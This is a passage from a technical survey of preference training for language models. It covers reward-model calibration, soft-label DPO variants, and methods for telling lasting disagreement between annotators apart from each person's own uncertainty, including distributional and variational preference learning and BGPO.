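Paired choices may not reveal the right proportions, because they don't determine which answers people rank first (see the section on checking uncertainty). Kim, Zhang and colleagues define proportional output by first choices, so they work with the range of shares that the votes allow. A related approach, Nash learning, looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head votes. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that methods of this kind can't match preferences exactly if their payoff is a smooth function of the choice rate.

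The answer most people choose can have a lower average value than the alternative. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) model each user's choices with a separate Bradley–Terry formula, in which the user values each answer between 0 and 1 and a reliability $k$ multiplies the difference between two values. Suppose $k=5$, 60% of users value A more by 0.5, and 40% value B more by 1. People then choose A about 56% of the time, although B is worth 0.1 more on average. A reward model that predicts 56% is perfectly calibrated but gives A the higher reward. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user judges only one pair, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average value at this $k$. RLHF and DPO have a much worse guarantee than Nash learning when there is a limit on how far the trained model can drift from its starting point. These are worst-case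 results, and typical losses may be far smaller.

### Geometric averaging

In 2024, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reported a conflict between predicting preferences and producing good text. The study compared DPO with two ways of using a soft target $p$ for the more likely winner, A. One was conservative DPO, the study's name for the soft-target loss from the section on training, with a separate target for each pair instead of a single smoothing rate.

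The other was the study's own method. It replaces the winner's probability in the DPO loss with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities, $\pi(A)^{p}\,\pi(B)^{1-p}$, and the loser's with $\pi(A)^{1-p}\,\pi(B)^{p}$. The reference policy's probabilities change in the same way. After taking logarithms and subtracting, almost everything cancels, and the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,d\big),$$

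where $d$ is DPO's usual score gap. The factor $2p-1$ is 1 for a unanimous pair, 0.4 for a 70% pair, 0.1 for a 55% pair and zero for a tie, so near-ties hardly affect training.

The table shows how strongly each loss widens the gap for a pair with a 70% target. A negative number means the loss narrows the gap.

| Loss | Gap of 0 | Gap of 0.85 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
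| Conservative DPO | 0.20 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Geometric averaging | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The two soft methods start out identically, but conservative DPO stops widening the gap once it corresponds to a predicted probability of 70%, while geometric averaging keeps widening it without limit. Geometric averaging therefore uses the soft target only to weight each pair, not as a probability to match.

The study illustrated the conflict with a bandit problem in which a policy chooses one of 100 actions. The reward rose steadily with each action, and the 500,000 training examples clustered around the 20th and 70th actions. The researchers fitted a reward with each loss and computed the policy as the data distribution multiplied by $e^r$. Conservative DPO fitted the data accurately, but its most probable action was in the low-reward region. DPO and geometric averaging gave more probability to high-reward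 actions.

That policy formula corresponds to $\beta=1$, which probably explains the result. Suppose a poor action is three times as common in the data as a good one. At $\beta=1$, the good action needs a reward advantage of more than 1.1 to become more probable than the poor one, but at $\beta=0.1$ it needs only 0.11. An accurate reward with a smaller $\beta$ could therefore have moved the policy too. DPO and geometric averaging get a similar effect by exaggerating the reward.

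The main experiments trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model. The soft targets came from the probabilities that the larger PaLM 2-L gave to the labels "(1)" and "(2)". The table shows how often each policy's answers beat PaLM 2-L's own.

| Task | Conservative DPO | DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday plans, such as seeing a film | 76.0% | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| Helpful dialogue | 83.3% | 86.2% | 88.9% |
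| Harmless dialogue | 75.0% | 75.4% | 77.7% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 17.2% | 16.9% | 19.3% |

Against plans written by GPT-4, the differences were larger, with win rates of 36%, 66% and 72%. Yet conservative DPO was, on average, the best of the three at identifying the better of two plans. All three did well on pairs like those in training. On pairs that included plans by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, DPO's accuracy fell from 94% to between 62% and 66%, while conservative DPO's fell the least.

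The experiment does show a conflict, but it may have more to do with $\beta$ than with soft targets. The policies always produced their most probable next token, which suits a policy that exaggerates preferences. The best $\beta$ was 0.3 for geometric averaging and 0.1 for DPO, but for a 70% pair the factor of 0.4 reduces 0.3 to an effective 0.12. In theory, lowering $\beta$ for conservative DPO would make its policy more decisive without changing the choice rates it predicts. The classification test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show that conservative DPO's probabilities were calibrated.

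PaLM 2-L, rather than people, supplied the soft targets and judged the results. It also wrote many of the competing answers. A policy that exaggerated PaLM 2-L's preferences would tend to win with the same model as judge, whether or not people liked its answers. The paper lists human votes as future work.

### Evidence from later studies

Later studies support the idea that a reward model can predict preferences well without training a good policy. *R-Align* (2026) found only a weak correlation, 0.37, between reward models' accuracy on human preference pairs and the performance of policies trained with them. The models' accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely. A score based on both accuracy and a check of the reasoning behind each verdict had a correlation of 0.95 with policy performance.

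*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy score strongly predicts how well a reward model does in best-of-N sampling. For RLHF, it also mattered whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a policy in training produces answers unlike those in a benchmark, so benchmark accuracy can mislead.

These studies measure accuracy, which is weak evidence of calibration. Thies and colleagues found that reward models that were better calibrated on RewardBench 2 tended to rank higher on its leaderboard, though the correlation was imperfect. That could be because better models are both more accurate and better calibrated.

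Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, came closer to a direct test by training policies with rewards that differed in calibration. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, and the reward was a judge's estimate of the probability that the final answer was correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled responses and did not show it the correct answer. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as training with the answer key (76.9%). Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points.

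The more relevant comparison is with a second judge, which used the same language model and calibration method but read its probabilities from the model's ordinary output. The second judge's calibration error on the policy's own answers was 0.141, compared with 0.074 for the first judge. But Agnihotri and Kapoor describe the hypothesis that the better-calibrated judge trains a better policy as only "partly" supported. The first judge also ranked answers more accurately, so even a clear advantage could not have been attributed to calibration alone. It was also less well calibrated on problems that the policy mostly failed, where it gave an average probability of 28% to answers that were correct 17% of the time. Since a maths answer is right or wrong, the experiment doesn't test preferences on which people disagree.

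### How preference training changes a model's confidence

Preference training also affects how confident a policy is in its factual answers. Here, calibration means that the policy's confidence matches how often its answers are correct, rather than how often people choose them.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where a trained model puts nearly all its probability on one option even if it is wrong. They tested four models after DPO or RLHF and found calibration errors of 14% to 20%. Temperature scaling reduced the errors to between 6% and 11%. Further training on 3,000 questions with known answers reduced them to between 2% and 7%, and the retrained models still won 46% to 62% of comparisons with the originals.

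Retraining beat temperature scaling less consistently on a test from outside the training data, doing clearly better for two models and slightly worse for the other two. Xiao, Hou and colleagues also chose these models partly for their poor calibration. The official Llama-3.1-8B model was decently calibrated, so preference training doesn't always harm calibration this much.

Slocum and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by starting from the same model each time. DPO made its calibration worse on two multiple-choice tests. Policies trained with more weight on variety became better calibrated than the starting model, with accuracy similar to DPO's. This supports the view that the usual penalty causes some of the overconfidence.

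A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I'm 90% sure", which may differ from the probability it assigns to the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that reward models often favour confident-sounding answers, correct or not, so policies trained with them learn to sound sure. Earlier work it cites found that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their answer probabilities, but still often too high.

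The problem persists in models trained to reason at length before answering. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces it partly to the narrow range of confidence levels that these models state at the start of training. If a model almost always states 95% confidence, reinforcement learning can rarely reward it for stating 60%. The proposed remedy is to train the model to state a wider range of confidence levels, based on its own sampled answers, before applying reinforcement learning. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

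## Can disagreement between people be told apart from uncertainty within each person?

An even split between two answers can come from disagreement between people or from uncertainty within each person. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, imagine asking two populations how Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône* makes them feel. In the first, half the viewers see a peaceful night and feel content, the other half think of a distant home and feel sad, and everyone is sure of their answer. In the second, every viewer is torn and might give either answer. A model that predicts 50% for each feeling is perfectly calibrated for both populations.

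Disagreement between people and uncertainty within each person call for different responses. If viewers fall into two camps, finding out which one a viewer belongs to makes their next answer almost certain, but knowing more about the viewer doesn't help if everyone is torn.

### Asking once and asking twice

If each person answers once and anonymously, both populations produce the same data, in which about half the answers are "content" and no answer helps predict another. Collecting a million answers instead of a hundred doesn't help tell the populations apart. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that any test based on such data will be wrong at least half the time for one of the two populations.

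Asking the same people again separates the two cases. The camps always repeat their answers, and torn people repeat theirs half the time. For mixtures of the two, let $p$ be one person's own rate of choosing A, and let a bar mean an average over people. Then

$$2\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\;-\;2\,\overline{p(1-p)}\;=\;2\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The difference between the probability that two different people disagree and the probability that one person changes their answer depends only on how much people vary in how often they choose a given answer. This variation is the lasting disagreement between them.

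| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain camps | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half 20% | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| Everyone torn | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Asking ten people the same question a second time is enough to tell the extreme cases apart, because if all ten were torn, they would all repeat their answers only about once in a thousand tries. The middle case needs about a hundred repeats on one question. A developer who only wants to know how much of a dataset's disagreement is lasting can pool repeats from many questions.

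The calculation assumes that people's second answers don't depend on their first. People who remember their first answer will look more certain than they are. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) is one of the few studies to measure both quantities. Five annotators each rated 60 images a second time, and the correlation was 0.79 between a person's two sets of ratings and 0.67 between different people. Read as shares of variance, these correlations suggest that lasting differences between people account for roughly a third of the variation they don't share, and fluctuation in each person's ratings accounts for the rest.

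Some people may have no preference. If forced to choose, they pick at random and look torn, even when asked twice. Saravanan and colleagues show that offering a "no preference" option measures how common this is, but doesn't reveal whether the remaining disagreement is lasting. They simulated questions on which people were noisy, divided or had no preference, with the same choice rates in all three cases. Single forced choices identified the type of question barely better than guessing. Repeating the question identified those on which people were divided, and the extra option identified those on which they had no preference, but distinguishing all three types required both.

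### Other evidence about the same person

A developer can also ask each person about several different items, which avoids the memory problem. Suppose two questions each offer a concise answer and a detailed one. People with fixed preferences choose the same style both times, while torn people give a mixed pair half the time. This works only if the same taste affects both questions. If one question divides people by their taste for brevity and the other by an unrelated taste for humour, people with fixed preferences give mixed pairs as often as torn people do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that binary choices can be insufficient to separate groups, and that people may need to give three-way or richer answers.

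Group labels can give a lower bound on lasting disagreement between people. If 80% of one party's supporters choose A and 20% of another's do, some of the split must come from differences between people. The labels can't show whether the 20% minority in each party holds a firm view or whether every supporter is uncertain. Similar choices across parties don't show that individuals are uncertain either, because people may be divided by something other than party.

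Stated confidence is easier to collect than a repeated judgment, because the annotator gives it along with the choice. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats low confidence and low reliability as signs of uncertain measurement, and disagreement between annotators as a sign that the item itself is uncertain. In the painting example, the camps would report high confidence and the torn viewers low confidence. But people use confidence scales differently, and someone can feel sure today and choose the other answer next week.

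### What one reward does with a divided group

Most reward models ignore this evidence and fit one score per answer to everyone's choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to people with differing preferences ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average rate at which people choose an answer over each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

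The Borda winner can lose a direct vote. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Chosen over the other two | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.20 | −1.24 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. It predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A, although only 40% do. B comes first because everyone ranks it above C. If the developer had left C out, or had never compared B with C, A would have come first. The 60% could also give A the highest Borda count by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO's ranking also follows the Borda count.

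Even if most people choose A over B, B may still be the better answer, because the majority may like the two almost equally while the minority strongly dislikes A. The choices would look the same if the majority cared far more. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, which helps the majority a little but greatly harms the students who needed the information.

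The ranking matches average value when the variation in people's valuations is independent and has the same distribution for every option. This assumption fits random errors of judgment fairly well but fits lasting disagreement between groups poorly, because the groups' valuations differ much more on some options than on others.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version is a reward model that predicts its own variance, of the kind described earlier. With means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, the predicted choice rate is

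$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

which is Thurstone's general model with a network supplying the spreads. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

They tested both models on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The models' input did not include which instruction applied to which pair. In the version with means and standard deviations, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined, a drop that would be expected from a hidden conflict between the instructions.

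The spread also had a practical use. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above a safe one 25% of the time. Ranking replies by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores cut this to 13% with the score-level version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. (The researchers tested the reward models' rankings and did not train policies with them.)

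Distributional preference learning still can't tell the two populations of viewers apart, because it treats both a person's momentary wavering and a lasting difference between people as hidden context. A wide spread in the predicted scores for an answer is a reason to investigate, but finding the cause requires other data.

### Inferring what kind of user is choosing

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train two networks together by variational inference. The first takes several choices by the same person and outputs a normal distribution over a list of numbers $z$ that describes that person. The second is a reward model that scores answers given $z$.

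Suppose, as a simplified version, that there are two equally common types of user, one that picks the concise answer 80% of the time and one that picks it 20% of the time. One concise choice raises the probability that a user is the first type to 80%, and three in a row raise it above 98%. Two concise and two detailed choices return it to its starting value of 50%. If we add an equally common third type that chooses at random, the same four choices make that type the most probable, at 55%. A model can therefore recognise a person who is torn between the answers only if its range of types includes such a person.

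The table shows how accurately GPT-2 reward models predicted simulated users' choices.

| Simulated users | Ordinary reward model | Distributional preference learning | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pet lovers, on pairs where they disagree | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two types | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 53% | 53% | 61% |

Each UltraFeedback user followed the dataset's ratings for a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and the researchers removed pairs on which all users agreed. A model that can't identify the user has little chance of predicting the remaining preferences well, so the 25-point gain is close to a best case. Real people are also harder to sort into types. In simulated robot tasks, the method needed half as many answers to adapt to a user when it chose informative questions.

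In Poddar and colleagues' method, each user's scores have their own scale, which makes it hard to train one policy for everybody. They therefore replaced each score with the average probability that the user would choose that option over others, which amounts to a Borda count within one type of user. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) continues this line of work and also infers a user's type from a small number of comparisons.

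### A set of rewards that reproduces the votes

Halpern and colleagues' method works without knowing who made each choice. They look for a small set of weighted reward functions in which the total weight of the functions that rank A above B equals the share of people who prefer A. They call such a set pairwise calibrated. If 70% of people prefer A, for example, functions with a total weight of 0.7 should rank A higher. A developer can train a separate policy on each function, then show users answers from several policies, let them pick a policy, or draw one at random.

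The set of reward functions can be small. If we drew $k$ people at random and knew their reward functions, the average squared error would be at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 functions would keep it to at most 0.01 for a population of any size. But nobody observes those functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for a single prompt. They also prove that a developer can drop functions that conflict sharply with most people's preferences and lose little calibration.

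In practice, the set is built one model at a time. The first model learns the vote shares, and each later one learns the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, two to four models often had a lower squared error than any single reward function could achieve. But in that comparison the single function can predict only 0% or 100%, so its squared error is at least 0.09 on a pair where the vote splits 70–30. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 70% by itself. The set adds several distinct rankings of the answers, each of which a policy could follow.

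These rankings may not match those of any real person. Halpern and colleagues point out that many different mixtures of people produce the same vote shares, so they aim to find any set of rankings that fits those shares. If every viewer were evenly torn between "content" and "sad", the method would put half its weight on each, just as it would if half the viewers were sure of "content" and the other half were sure of "sad".

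### A temperature for each value group

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, sort judgments into groups by the values behind them. The groups can come from clustering annotators' written reasons, from an established list of human values, or from traits such as age and ethnicity. For preference pairs, each group $k$ has its own scores $r_k$ and its own temperature $u_k$:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_k(A)-r_k(B)}{u_k}\right).$$

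As in temperature scaling, a higher temperature moves a group's choice rates towards 50%. Giving each group its own temperature relaxes the assumption that everyone chooses equally reliably, which earlier made a reward model undervalue medical accuracy.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, the researchers compared predicted with actual choice rates within each group by fitting a straight line, whose ideal slope is 1. Their method had an average slope of 1.00 and an accuracy of 64%, compared with 1.13 and 61% for a model trained on majority labels. Giving each group its own output layer did nearly as well, with a slope of 0.96 and an accuracy of 63%, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing the groups.

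A high temperature could mean that the members of a group are each uncertain or that they disagree with one another, and Parappan and Henao acknowledge that groups built from limited data may still contain such disagreement. The method also requires knowing which group a new judgment belongs to. In the datasets where written reasons determine the group, a reason may reveal the choice, which could make the predictions look better than they would be for a new person.

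### Belief-Grouped Policy Optimization

Li and colleagues designed Belief-Grouped Policy Optimization (BGPO) to make a language model describe the people behind a prediction. Given a question, the model lists up to four beliefs that people might hold. For each belief, it gives the share of people who hold it, the groups they tend to come from, and how they would divide among the answers. The overall prediction is the average of these answer distributions, weighted by each belief's share.

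They measure what a single pooled prediction loses by the mutual information between a person's choice and their belief,

$$I(Y;B)=H(\bar p)-\overline{H(p)},$$

where $H$ is the entropy and the bar now means an average over beliefs. This has the same form as the expected information gain used to choose questions, with beliefs in place of versions of the reward model. The loss is one bit per answer for two certain camps of equal size and zero for torn people. If the camps choose "content" 90% and 10% of the time, it is 0.53 bits. A group label recovers only part of this. If a label matches a viewer's belief 80% of the time, people with one label choose "content" 74% of the time and people with the other 26%. Knowing the label recovers 0.17 of the 0.53 bits.

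Training has to decide which belief each recorded choice should inform, although nobody recorded the beliefs. BGPO uses Bayes' rule. If belief $k$ has share $w_k$, a fraction $\eta_k(g)$ of its holders carry label $g$, and they choose answer $y$ with probability $U_k(y)$, its share of the credit for one person's choice is

$$r_k(y,g)=\frac{w_k\,\eta_k(g)\,U_k(y)}{\sum_j w_j\,\eta_j(g)\,U_j(y)}.$$

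In the example with camps at 90% and 10%, when a viewer answers "sad", 90% of the credit for that answer goes to the belief about a distant home. The share rises to 97% if the viewer also has the label common among people who hold that belief. Each belief's prediction gets a log score on the choices credited to it.

For every question, the training process goes through these steps:

1. The model writes four lists from the question alone, and four more after seeing four people's choices and labels.
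2. It predicts the choices of each belief's holders twice, without access to the people's answers.
3. Each list earns a reward for predicting four other people's choices and labels, minus a small charge per belief.
4. Each prediction competes only with the other prediction for the same belief. Otherwise rare beliefs, which have few choices to be wrong about, would always win.

The lists written after seeing some choices help find rare beliefs. A view held by 10% of people turns up in a group of four about a third of the time, even if the model would never have generated it without their choices as input. After training, the model is given only the question.

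Li and colleagues tested BGPO on five benchmarks with two small Qwen models. The table shows the larger model's conditional divergence, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its predictions and human choices, averaged across annotator groups (lower is better).

| Benchmark and annotator groups | Before training | Exact-match reward | Best alternative | BGPO | Reduction from best alternative |
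|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, US surveys by party | 0.070 | 0.190 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 44% |
| GlobalOpinionQA, surveys by country | 0.104 | 0.235 | 0.058 | 0.045 | 22% |
| DICES, chatbot safety by race | 0.073 | 0.144 | 0.056 | 0.040 | 28% |
| ArtELingo, emotions about art by language | 0.572 | 0.453 | 0.316 | 0.302 | 4% |
| PARA, photo ratings by experience | 0.628 | 0.404 | 0.220 | 0.203 | 7% |

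The exact-match reward is 1 if the model names the answer that a particular person gave and 0 otherwise. The model gets the most reward by always naming the most common answer, so training with GRPO on this reward moved it towards that answer. On all three text benchmarks, the model ended up further from people's choices than before training.

BGPO's gains on text are large, but they don't all come from telling beliefs apart. On OpinionQA, the divergence also fell by 44% when measured against everyone's pooled choices, which a model that outputs a single distribution could in principle match perfectly. BGPO also generated up to three times as much text per question in training as the alternatives. The share of information in the group labels that its predictions captured is a more specific measure. For the larger model, this share was 56% on OpinionQA, compared with 22% for the best alternative,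 but only 13% on GlobalOpinionQA and 3% to 7% on the image benchmarks.

Averages can hide errors in individual lists. For one landscape painting, BGPO predicted that 41% of Arabic-language annotators would choose awe, but 80% did. It also gave a 37% share to a belief that favoured sadness, though no annotator chose it.

To check the beliefs directly, Li and colleagues built CLEVR-Belief, a set of computer-generated scenes in which each simulated rater follows a fixed rule for picking the large, metal, red or leftmost object. Only 10% follow the red rule, and the labels match the rules 70% of the time. BGPO assigned raters to the right rules almost perfectly, and its divergence for the rarest rule was 0.018, compared with 0.36 for the better of two methods that relied on labels. However, the benchmark only tests disagreement between raters, because none of them is torn between rules.

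BGPO cannot avoid the identification problem, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. With one answer per person, the data determine only how often people with each label give each answer, so every list of beliefs that reproduces those rates gets the same score before the penalty for extra beliefs. If the labels are uninformative, one belief that gives both answers equal probability explains an even split as well as two opposing, certain beliefs do. The penalty then favors the single belief, even when people really are divided into two opposing groups.

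Informative labels rule out some explanations but still leave more than one. In the example, the rates of 74% and 26% fit camps that choose an option 90% and 10% of the time, with labels that are right 80% of the time. They fit equally well with perfectly certain camps and labels that are right 74% of the time. Both explanations use two beliefs, so selecting between them depends on the language model's background knowledge. The selection may often be right, since the model's training data covers a great deal about why people disagree, but the observed choices don't favor either explanation.

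### Is disagreement an error or an opinion?

Methods such as robust DPO treat minority votes as possible mistakes. This is appropriate when a question has a correct answer and people sometimes get it wrong, or when the variation is arbitrary and nobody cares about it. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, notes that higher agreement can mean less random variation in where people mark an event's start and end. It can also mean that meaningful differences have disappeared.

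Disagreements about chatbot answers often have recognisable reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed examples from each of two datasets and found that people differed over length, formatting, taste, and whether and how the chatbot should refuse. Removing the minority's votes on such questions makes the data more consistent, but it also makes the model worse for the minority. Still, a plausible reason for a choice doesn't prove that the annotator holds a firm view. Someone with only a slight preference for bullet points may choose differently tomorrow.

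Whether to keep a disagreement depends both on how stable people's choices are and on whether the right answer varies from person to person.

| | People repeat their choices | People change their choices |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is correct | A shared misunderstanding or bias, which needs an expert check | Slips, which a developer can average out or correct |
| The best answer depends on the person | Opinions, which a model should keep and match to the right user | Near-ties, where either answer will do or the question needs clarifying |

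Asking annotators the same question again can distinguish disagreement between people from uncertainty within each person, but it can't show whether their judgments are valid. An annotator who always picks the longer proof will pick it again, whether or not it is the better proof. Even a stable opinion shouldn't always appear in a model's output in proportion to how many people hold it. Halpern and colleagues suggest that on highly contested issues a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is safer than reflecting the population's views.

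When dissent reflects both real differences of opinion and slips, asking people the same question again can help to estimate the flip rate that noise-corrected losses need. Suppose 70% of people choose A, and 10% of people change their answer when asked again. If everyone has a definite preference and slips at a rate $\varepsilon$, they change their answer with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which equals 10% when $\varepsilon$ is about 5%. The corrected share for A is then 72%, so nearly all the dissent is real. Treating all the dissent as error would instead give a flip rate of 30% and unanimous support for A. If some of the people who changed their answers were undecided, the flip rate is below 5%, and even the correction from 70% to 72% is too large.
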